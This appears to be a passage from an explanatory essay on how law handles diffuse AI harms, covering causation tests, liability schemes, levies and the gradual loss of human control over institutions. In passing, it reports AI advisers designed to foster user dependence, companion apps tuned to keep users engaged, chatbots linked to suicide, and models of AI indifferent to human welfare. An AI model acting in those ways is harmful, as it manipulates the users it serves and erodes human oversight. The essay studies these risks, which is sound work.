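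In a hypothetical example, ten AI companies each carelessly release an assistant that lowers a measure of public knowledge by one point, for a total fall of ten points. Serious harm begins once the measure has fallen by five. If any one company had been careful, the measure would still have fallen by nine, so no company is a but-for cause of the serious harm. If only five companies had been careless, each would have been a but-for cause, so the carelessness of five more lets all ten deny but-for causation.

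The American scholar Richard Wright proposed a solution in 1985. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, he built on the work of H.L.A. Hart, Tony Honoré and J.L. Mackie. Under his NESS test, an act is a cause if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions. Any five of the ten companies together lower the measure by five points, which is enough for serious harm. If one of the five is removed, the other four lower it by only four points, which isn't enough. Every company belongs to such a set of five, so all ten are causes.

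Other numbers give other answers.

| Invented example | Total fall | Without the largest company | But-for causes | Causes under NESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten companies, 1 point each | 10 | 9 | None | All ten |
| One company 4.5 points, nine others 0.5 each | 9 | 4.5 | The largest | All ten |
| One company 5 points, nine others 0.1 each | 5.9 | 0.9 | The largest | The largest |

In the second row the largest company is decisive, but a small one still passes the NESS test because the two together reach exactly five points. In the last row the largest company reaches five by itself, and none of the others is a necessary part of any sufficient set.

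The UK Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in an insurance dispute, *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021). Some businesses had insurance against losses from a disease occurring nearby, typically within 25 miles. Their insurers argued that the government would have imposed its COVID-19 restrictions even without the local cases. The court held that every case in the country was an equally effective cause of the restrictions. It compared this with twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen could have done it. But the court was deciding what the insurers had agreed to cover, not whether anyone had wronged someone else.

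Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, objects that tests based on causal sets can make a defendant liable when its conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. The conduct of each of the ten companies fits that description. Two years later, the highest court in Massachusetts told trial judges to use the but-for test in most negligence cases, even those with several alleged causes. Under that test, however, none of the ten careless companies counts as a cause of the serious harm, which is plainly the wrong result. NESS describes the example better.

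Establishing causation under NESS does not settle liability, however. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, separates causation from the questions of who is legally responsible and who finally pays, and discusses a "no worse off" limit on liability. Suppose nine of the ten companies acted lawfully and one was careless. The nine lawful points would have caused serious harm anyway, so the careless company has a good argument that it made nobody worse off. If all ten acted lawfully, Robertson's procedure can't be applied, because there is no careless conduct to correct.

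The test also requires knowing which sets are sufficient, and nobody knows where serious harm to public knowledge begins. The blog post *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020) replies to two philosophers who held that one person's greenhouse gas emissions never make a difference. It argues that if a large amount does harm and a small enough amount does not, some increment must take the total from harmless to harmful. A company therefore can't accept that the total is harmful and also deny that any single contribution could matter.

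But a chance of having made the difference is not enough for damages. If the threshold could equally be at any whole number from one to twenty, and the other nine companies have lowered the measure by nine points, the tenth company has a one-in-twenty chance of taking the measure past the threshold. A regulator might reasonably act on that chance before the product's release, but a court that requires a probability above 50 per cent could not.

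### Drivers, bomber crews and housing officers

*Rights against Polluters* (Kernohan, 1995) uses Feinberg's term *accumulative harm* for harm that many people's actions cause together, though no single action is enough to cause it. For example, a city's traffic can make the air unhealthy even though one car's exhaust hurts nobody. Kernohan argues that individual rights cannot justify protecting people from such harm when it affects the public at large, and that regulation should protect their interests instead. A right implies that somebody has a duty, and a driver whose exhaust hurts nobody doesn't seem to have broken one.

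Kernohan (1998) extended the comparison to "cultural pollution". By this he meant false assumptions about who deserves what, which spread unnoticed and damage people's self-respect and their knowledge of what is worthwhile. This is close to epistemic degradation. He proposed that the state take a strong role in reforming the culture, which is what the sceptics fear.

The American philosopher Christopher Kutz starts with the people who contribute to a harm. Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* describes Kutz's main example, the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. About a thousand aircraft took part, and as many people would have died if only 999 had flown, so each airman could say that he made no difference. Kutz thinks each airman is accountable anyway, because he intentionally took part in what the group did. On this view, an engineer who helped tune the companion app's replies to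 goodbyes can't excuse herself by saying that a colleague would have done it.

Kutz (2010), in *Problematic Accountability*, a chapter of a book first published in 2000, recognizes that this doesn't cover everything. He calls pollution an "unstructured collective harm" because polluters share no project in which they intend to take part. Ten competing AI companies are more like polluters than like a bomber force, unless they coordinate.

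Later philosophers have tried to fill this gap. Brölde, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Fault Is It?*, broaden the idea of a causal contribution and ask whether people acted voluntarily and could foresee the result. *Climate Change, Collective Harm and Legitimate Coercion* argues that people can be responsible as a "putative group" for the predictable combined effects of their separate acts, and uses this to defend laws that force people to cut emissions. Justifying legislation seems the better use of the idea for AI too, since a legislature can act on predictable total harm without deciding how much each contributor is to blame.

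Smuha finds this "many hands" problem at three levels, and the law copes with them unequally. The town's housing office can illustrate all three.

One company might supply an AI system's model, another the applicants' data and a third the program that combines them, so that nobody can tell which component caused an application to be wrongly refused. Legislators can deal with this through joint and several liability, which lets a claimant recover her whole loss from any one of the responsible companies and leaves the companies to divide the cost among themselves. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, would authorise such liability across the AI value chain and treat the developers of the most advanced models as manufacturers.

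Within the *organisation*, one manager bought the software, another cut the staff, and a caseworker stopped checking. The law already covers this, because an employer is liable for its employees' carelessness at work. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, thinks this doctrine could suit AI very well.

Responsibility is hardest to assign at the level of the *network*. The housing office, the largest employer and the bank share no owner or product, and each may have bought good software. Joint liability along a supply chain doesn't cover them, because they aren't in the same chain.

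### Liability by market share

Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules on causation when they were sure that somebody in a group had done wrong. The best-known case is the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent a miscarriage. Sindell later developed a tumour and precancerous growths, which she blamed on the drug. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and after so many years she couldn't find out which one had made her mother's pills.

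In an older Californian case, two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man. He couldn't prove whose shot hit his eye, so the court made each hunter prove that it wasn't his. Sindell couldn't rely on that rule alone, because she had sued only a few of the 200 companies and the one that made the pills might not be among them. The court instead let her sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES her mother might have taken. Each would pay according to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. One company was already out of the case because it started making DES only after Sindell was born.

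Justice Richardson dissented because a company might have to pay for an injury it probably did not cause. The majority answered that, over many such cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done, but this is true only if every pill was equally dangerous.

AI assistants don't meet this condition. In the Turkish mathematics experiment, only the chatbot that gave answers lowered exam scores, but under market-share liability the maker of the hint version would be just as liable. Most diffuse harms also have no equivalent of the tumour in Sindell. Lior notes that market-share liability for AI has been either little explored or rejected, and these two problems are good reasons for caution.

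Measuring market shares would be easier than it was for DES because AI companies keep records of use, although a court would have to choose between counting users, hours and answers. But those records can also identify the assistant a person used, so market-share liability is usually unnecessary. Karin knows which assistant she used, and her difficulty is proving what it did to her. The father with the fever medicine has a problem more like Sindell's because he can't tell whose model wrote the pages, but nobody records how much of the text on the internet each model wrote.

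Sindell also argued that the companies had acted together. The court replied that relying on competitors' tests and marketing methods is common in any industry and doesn't amount to a joint plan. AI companies that copy a rival's flattering chatbot could make the same defense. A claimant might do better with an earlier case about blasting caps, in which six manufacturers made up almost the whole American industry and had left some safety work to their trade association. There are also few leading AI developers, but the claimant would have to show that they jointly controlled the risk.

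### Liability for increasing a risk

English courts developed a different exception for mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that asbestos causes. The typical victim had worked for several employers who wrongly exposed him to asbestos dust, and doctors couldn't tell whose dust was responsible. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords held that an employer could be liable if it had materially increased the risk.

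In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. According to Pinsent Masons' *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, Parliament quickly changed the law to let mesothelioma victims recover full damages from any one employer.

In *Sienkiewicz*, the UK Supreme Court held Enid Costello's employer liable in full for her illness, although the employer had added only 18 per cent to the asbestos she breathed in from the general environment. The chance that the employer's dust caused the illness was therefore roughly 18 in 118, or 15 per cent.

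The exception is narrower than this result suggests. In *Barker*, Lord Hoffmann required the other possible causes to work in the same way as the defendant's. The Lords had refused to help a premature baby who went blind after doctors gave him too much oxygen, because several unrelated conditions could also have blinded him. Karin's case would resemble the baby's, because her stress, her age and her years of caring for her mother could also have caused her harm. If research ruled those out and left only the three assistants she had used, her case would look more like *Fairchild*. She would still have to prove that their makers broke a duty to her.

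Industrial deafness is a better model for skill erosion. Lord Phillips distinguished diseases that exposure triggers from conditions, such as deafness, that get worse with each exposure. Courts can divide responsibility for the second kind, at least roughly. In *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), shipyard workers had lost their hearing over decades, but the judge found that their employers were careless only from 1963, when they should have known how to protect the workers, so the employers paid only for the hearing lost after that.

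A court could treat Karin's loss in the same way. Suppose her score fell by 12 points in 2027 and 8 in 2028, and the company's own tests revealed the danger at the end of 2027. The company might owe her only for the 8 points she lost after that. This method separates a lawful cause from a wrongful one, which market-share liability and *Fairchild* don't do, but it requires yearly measurements of the person who sues.

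### Funds, levies and insurance pools

A compensation fund avoids the question of fault. The American scheme for vaccine injuries collects a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. Someone whose injury and its timing match an official table normally doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it.

Tran finds considerable academic support for no-fault compensation for harm from AI, but much less for having the state pay for it. Governments backed vaccine compensation schemes because they needed people to get vaccinated. AI is mostly a commercial product, so public funding could leave taxpayers covering the losses from products that companies profit from.

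Nuclear power offers a model with several layers. Under the Paris Convention, an operator is liable without fault, and all claims go to the operator, not its suppliers. Tran lists minimum cover of €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member countries together, or €1.5 billion in all. Pools of insurers share the risk so that one accident can't ruin any of them.

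This arrangement assumes an accident and an obvious operator. Tran expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and over who should be liable, since the companies that build products on other companies' models are often too small to bear the liability. The paper suggests that strict liability, funds and shared insurance could each play a role in combination, but it deliberately proposes no particular scheme. Insurers can price a rare disaster, but a gradual decline in public knowledge involves no single event that would trigger a payout.

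A levy can be charged even if no company has done wrong and nobody can identify a victim. Suppose AI companies with combined sales of €50 billion pay 0.2 per cent, which raises €100 million. Divided among 50 million users, that is €2 each, and it restores nobody's skills. The same money could pay for 50,000 trainees to take a €2,000 course of supervised practice without AI. But a flat levy gives companies no reason to improve their products, so legislators would have to charge less for designs that tests show to be safer.

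| Workaround | Known injury | Uniform product | Measurable share | Wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-share liability | Required, usually missing | Required, missing | Required, and usage records could supply it | Required |
| Increased-risk liability | Required, usually missing | Causes must work in the same way, which is often doubtful | Required if courts divide the damages | Required |
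| Compensation fund | Required to decide who gets paid, usually missing | Not required | Not required to pay claimants | Not required |
| Levy spent on prevention | Not required, though evidence of harm helps to justify it | Not required | Sales figures are enough | Not required |
| Insurance pool | Required to set prices, missing for slow harm | Not required, but insurers must be able to compare risks | Helps to set premiums | Depends on the liability insured |

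### When users are part of the cause

An AI assistant mostly affects people who choose to use it, unlike asbestos, which workers inhaled involuntarily. A company can therefore argue that the user caused her own loss.

Under the NESS test this is a poor argument, because Karin's decisions and the assistant's design can both be necessary elements of the same set. English law often takes a similar view. According to e-lawresources' *Fairchild v Glenhaven*, the claimant in *Barker* left the defendant's employment, worked for himself as a plasterer for 20 years and was exposed to asbestos three more times. The defendant argued that the later exposure barred his claim. The Law Gazette's *Damages in an indivisible injury case* reported that this argument failed, though the trial judge reduced Mr Barker's damages by 20 per cent because he had been careless of his own safety.

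A deliberate act can break the chain of causation, unless the defendant had a duty to guard against that act. In *Reeves v Metropolitan Police* (1999), officers left a cell door hatch open, and a prisoner they knew to be a suicide risk hanged himself. The House of Lords held the police liable for half the damages. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that American courts must now decide whether existing law covers companies whose chatbots contribute to suicide or violence.

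The companion-app user has the best answer to this defence, because the company designed its replies to keep her talking and can hardly call her continued use an independent cause. The trainee surveyor let software write his reports because it was easier, and nobody steered him into it. Karin's case falls between these two, and a court that accepted the rest of her claim would probably reduce her damages.

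When the harm is a loss of public knowledge, users also contribute to it. Each of the ten companies may lower the measure by a point only because a million people stop checking what they read, and their mistakes then mislead their neighbours. Nobody would sue a million people for a millionth of a point each. Governments faced the same difficulty with exhaust fumes and dealt with it mainly by making manufacturers build cleaner cars. An AI company likewise controls its assistant, which is a good reason to put the duty on the company. But the company can't stop an employer from telling staff to use the assistant for everything, or make a housing office keep someone who can overrule the assistant.

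## Whether a shrinking human say in institutions is a legal harm at all

Aggregate disempowerment is the hardest of the four harms for the law to address, because people would be complaining about losing control over decisions that may have improved. For example, a housing office where nobody can overrule the software may still allocate flats well, perhaps faster and more fairly than its old staff did.

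### How people could lose influence without anyone breaking a rule

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), first circulated that January as *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes the best-known case that this loss matters. The argument begins with why institutions serve people now. Some reasons are explicit, such as voters' power to remove a government and customers' freedom to leave a shop. Others come from institutions' dependence on people. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and a company needs workers, so both have a reason to look after people even when nobody is voting.

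AI could weaken a state's dependence on its workers. Suppose taxes on wages supply half of a state's revenue. A general strike that stops all wages for a month costs the state about 4 per cent of its yearly revenue. If AI does most of the work and that share falls to 5 per cent, the same strike costs about 0.4 per cent. Workers still have the legal right to strike, but the government has much less reason to listen to them.

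Each employer or office hands work over to AI software because it is cheaper or better, and one that refuses may lose out to those that don't. The effects then spread between the economy and politics, because companies with more economic power can buy more political influence, and politicians decide which companies prosper. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually become unable to reverse this process, and would count that as an existential catastrophe even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

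*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* highlights the paper's point that societies have so far needed a culture whose customs keep people alive and productive, but would no longer need one if nobody needed human work. Sharma and colleagues, who studied disempowerment in conversations with Claude, expect an earlier stage in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well.

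All this is a forecast, and the evidence for it is mostly analogy. One comparison is with states that rely on oil revenue, which need little from taxpayers and often give them little say. Norway is a counterexample, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil, so strong institutions may survive the change if they are already in place.

### Would people really let this happen?

Some AI safety researchers object that AI systems would still have human owners. If each system does what its owner wants, the owner keeps the profits and can ask it for advice on staying in control. Power would then be concentrated among a few people, rather than lost by humanity as a whole.

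One reply is that owners compete with one another. A chief executive who sees her company doing damage can close a department, but she can't stop her rivals from doing the same damage. Owners might also lose control of what they own. A guest interviewed by Wilbin compared people who own an economy but neither produce nor decide anything to figurehead kings, though he thought this outcome was far from certain. For a resident who can't find anyone with the authority to approve her application, it makes little difference whether a machine or a distant shareholder has the power she lost, but it would matter to a court, because she can sue the shareholder's company.

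Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse. He thinks they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In his view, people who feel threatened usually organise, and their resistance can redirect a technology or reverse its spread. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of a smooth decline, but resistance works best while people still have something to withhold, so it may have to come early.

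*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models that condition as a bargain in which people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. If AI makes those resources five times as productive, people need a fifth of them to be as well off as they were before AI. Suppose that a fifth is also enough to sustain the work people do, and that they have no other way to put pressure on the AI. An AI that gives no weight to their welfare then gains from giving up that fifth only if it could produce less than 80 per cent of its full output without them. Above that level, no bargain leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other.

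The model assumes, without proving, that AI will come to need people less. Mohseni also reports the economist Robin Hanson's hope that people could live on what they own under a law that all parties accept. But such a law protects people only as long as someone enforces it. Property rights protect retired people today partly because judges and police officers are human and expect to retire themselves.

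### Measuring what one person loses

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) proposes an index for a much smaller version of the problem. The index is what a person could have attained without an AI adviser minus what she attains with one. It is positive if she has lost out and negative if the advice helped.

Suppose Karin, the hotel manager, makes 100 business decisions a year and would get 70 right alone. In 40 of them, she now follows her assistant's advice without checking it. She makes the other 60 as well as before and gets 42 right. She can guarantee only those 42, because the advice might be wrong every time.

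| Accuracy of the advice | Right alone | Guaranteed with the assistant | Actually right | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70 | 42 | 78 | −8 |
| 50% | 70 | 42 | 62 | +8 |

In both cases, the number of good decisions Karin can guarantee falls by 28, or 40 per cent, which is exactly the share of decisions she has handed over. The index still counts the benefit of a helpful adviser, so it shows a gain in the first row. It also counts the effects of past steering. If Karin signed a bad ten-year contract on the assistant's advice, the index includes her losses under it even if she never opens the app again.

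Oberman also examines when there is an incentive to make users dependent. In his example, a developer rewards the adviser for users' approval, and dependent users approve more readily. Replies that build dependence lower approval at first and raise it later. With the values he chose, the later gain outweighs the early loss in sessions of 16 exchanges, but not in sessions of 15 or fewer. A regulator could therefore reduce the incentive by requiring assistants to reset their memory, although users would lose the benefits of that memory.

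The index measures one person's relationship with one adviser, and Oberman describes his guarantee as "per-relationship, not systemic". If 10,000 people in a town were all in the first row of the table, their scores would add up to a large gain. But if they all used the same assistant, its developer could influence 40 per cent of their decisions with one update. The index would show no loss until the developer used that power.

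### The right to vote

The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees free elections to the legislature, and some courts protect more than the act of voting. In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the country's use of voting computers had been unconstitutional, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without special technical knowledge. An AI system that counted votes in a way nobody could follow would face the same objection.

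The German court has also protected the power a vote carries. In its 1993 ruling on the Maastricht Treaty, it held that parliament would violate the right to vote by giving European institutions so much power that parliamentary elections lost their democratic substance. A voter could bring this complaint without having lost more than other voters. In 2009 the court accepted the Lisbon Treaty but required legislators to give parliament a stronger role in European decisions.

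This right comes closer than any other existing right to covering aggregate disempowerment. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a future in which people "retain voting rights and formal authority" while automated systems make the real decisions. A German voter could argue that her vote had lost its substance in a similar way. However, the court developed its rule mainly for powers that parliament transfers to Europe by law. A ministry that relies on software has not transferred any power in that sense and could, in theory, switch the software off. The rule also doesn't cover the town's bank or largest employer, because neither is elected.

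A voter would also need evidence. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 with common safeguards. These estimates come from the equations he chose, not from observations of any government, so a court should give them little weight.

### Competition and labour law

Competition law would cover part of the loss if one dominant company supplied software to the housing office, the bank and the employer, and shut out its rivals. The European Commission could fine the company or, in a serious case, order it to sell part of its business. But ten competing suppliers could replace the town's staff just as thoroughly, and competition would probably speed this up.

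The same law could even obstruct a remedy. If the region's banks agreed that a person must decide every loan, they would risk breaching Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its examples of restricted conduct include agreements that limit "technical development". To keep the agreement, the banks might have to show that it brought economic benefits and gave customers a fair share of them.

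Labour law protects workers' say more directly. In Germany, employees can elect a works council, and the employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff. The employer must also inform the council of plans to use AI. But in 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, partly because the employer could not see what staff did in those accounts. If an employer replaces a whole department, the council can usually insist on compensation for the staff but can't veto the change.

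In a German limited company, workers' share of the seats on the supervisory board depends on the number of employees. Workers' representatives fill half the seats if the company has more than 2,000 employees, a third if it has between 501 and 2,000, and usually none if it has fewer. A company that used AI to shrink from 2,400 employees to 1,900 and then to 450 would end its workers' say on the board without breaking any rule.

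### Limits on handing over decisions

Public bodies face stricter limits than companies on what they can delegate. German administrative law lets software issue an official decision on its own only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves no discretion. If a housing office may take hardship into account, for example, a person has to decide. But an official who approves 300 software recommendations in six hours has an average of 72 seconds for each, and the office can still describe these as human decisions.

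American law also gives considerable weight to formal authority. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court let a federal agency use a private company's calculations to set a charge on telecommunications firms because the agency kept the final say. By the same reasoning, an official who can reject software's advice may satisfy the law even if she almost never rejects it.

The EU's Court of Justice came much closer to the real problem in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, because it considered what determined the outcome and not just who formally made the decision. The GDPR restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA calculated credit scores and said that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Still, the rule protects individual applicants,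 who can have their own cases reconsidered but can't make the office rehire the people who once knew how to run it.

British company law also requires directors to exercise independent judgement, so a board that adopted every proposal from an AI system without considering it would probably breach its duties. But directors owe those duties to the company, and usually only the company or its shareholders can enforce them. Directors must consider the interests of employees and the local community, but neither group can sue if the directors do so and automate anyway.

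### Who could sue over the town

Suppose a residents' association wants a court to restore human control over the housing office, the bank and the largest employer.

| Existing interest | Who could sue whom | Possible order | What it would not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free elections | A voter, the state | A verifiable election or a stronger role for parliament | Routine reliance on software, and private companies |
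| Competition | An authority, rival or customer, a dominant supplier | Access for rivals or the sale of a business | Replacement of staff by many competing suppliers |
| Labour and co-determination | A works council, the employer | Consultation, negotiation or compensation | The decision to employ fewer people |
| Public delegation | A rejected applicant, the housing office | A new decision by a person | Quick human approval of almost everything |
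| Directors' duties | The company or its shareholders, the directors | Compensation to the company | Losses to residents |

The association could support a voter or a rejected applicant, but none of these interests clearly gives it a case of its own. For that, it would need a law like the Dutch one that let Urgenda sue on behalf of the population. It could then ask a court to make the housing office keep enough trained staff to work without the software, test them once a year and publish how many automated refusals they reversed. A judge could check compliance with such an order much more easily than with an order to "restore human influence".

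Even a successful suit against the housing office would restore human control over only one of the three institutions, because the bank and the employer would still be free to automate. To stop them, the association would have to show that they owed residents a duty to keep human decision-makers, and then prove causation when many lawful acts add up.

### Why alignment researchers see a harm that courts miss

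Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, ask whether people want the outcome and can still correct it, while a court asks whether a defendant broke a duty or violated a right. If every step is lawful, voluntary and profitable, human control can decline for decades without giving anyone grounds to sue. Residents can still vote, appeal and change banks, so they can't point to a day when they lost a right.

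The problem also affects the last resort in constitutional theory, the people's right to reform or replace a government that no longer serves them. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) discusses early American constitutions that recognised this right. New Hampshire's reserves it for cases where "all other means of redress are ineffectual". According to the article, constitutional limits hold only if the public can recognise a breach and respond together, but when power is delegated gradually, there may be no breach for the public to recognise.

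Specialists in AI risk sometimes leave the subject out as well. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for Australia's industry department, expressly excludes it, though it recognises that people as a whole can lose power even when each handover to AI looks reasonable and remains well controlled. The exclusion makes sense because the guide is written largely for organisations that use AI agents, and none of them could solve the problem alone. But it leaves lawyers and regulators to work out how legal doctrine should adapt, and their existing rules mostly cover one organisation or one decision at a time.

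A more workable aim for the law is to protect people's ability to take back decisions they have delegated. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment if people keep effective decision rights, can replace the system and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. A legislature could require all three without deciding how much delegation is too much. Sahoo similarly wants constitutional limits on delegation and some important decisions reserved for human deliberation, even though this is slower.

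The difficulty is that keeping six trained people in the housing office at €60,000 each costs the town €360,000 a year, and it may seldom need them. A council looking for savings will be tempted to cut their jobs in any year when the software works well.
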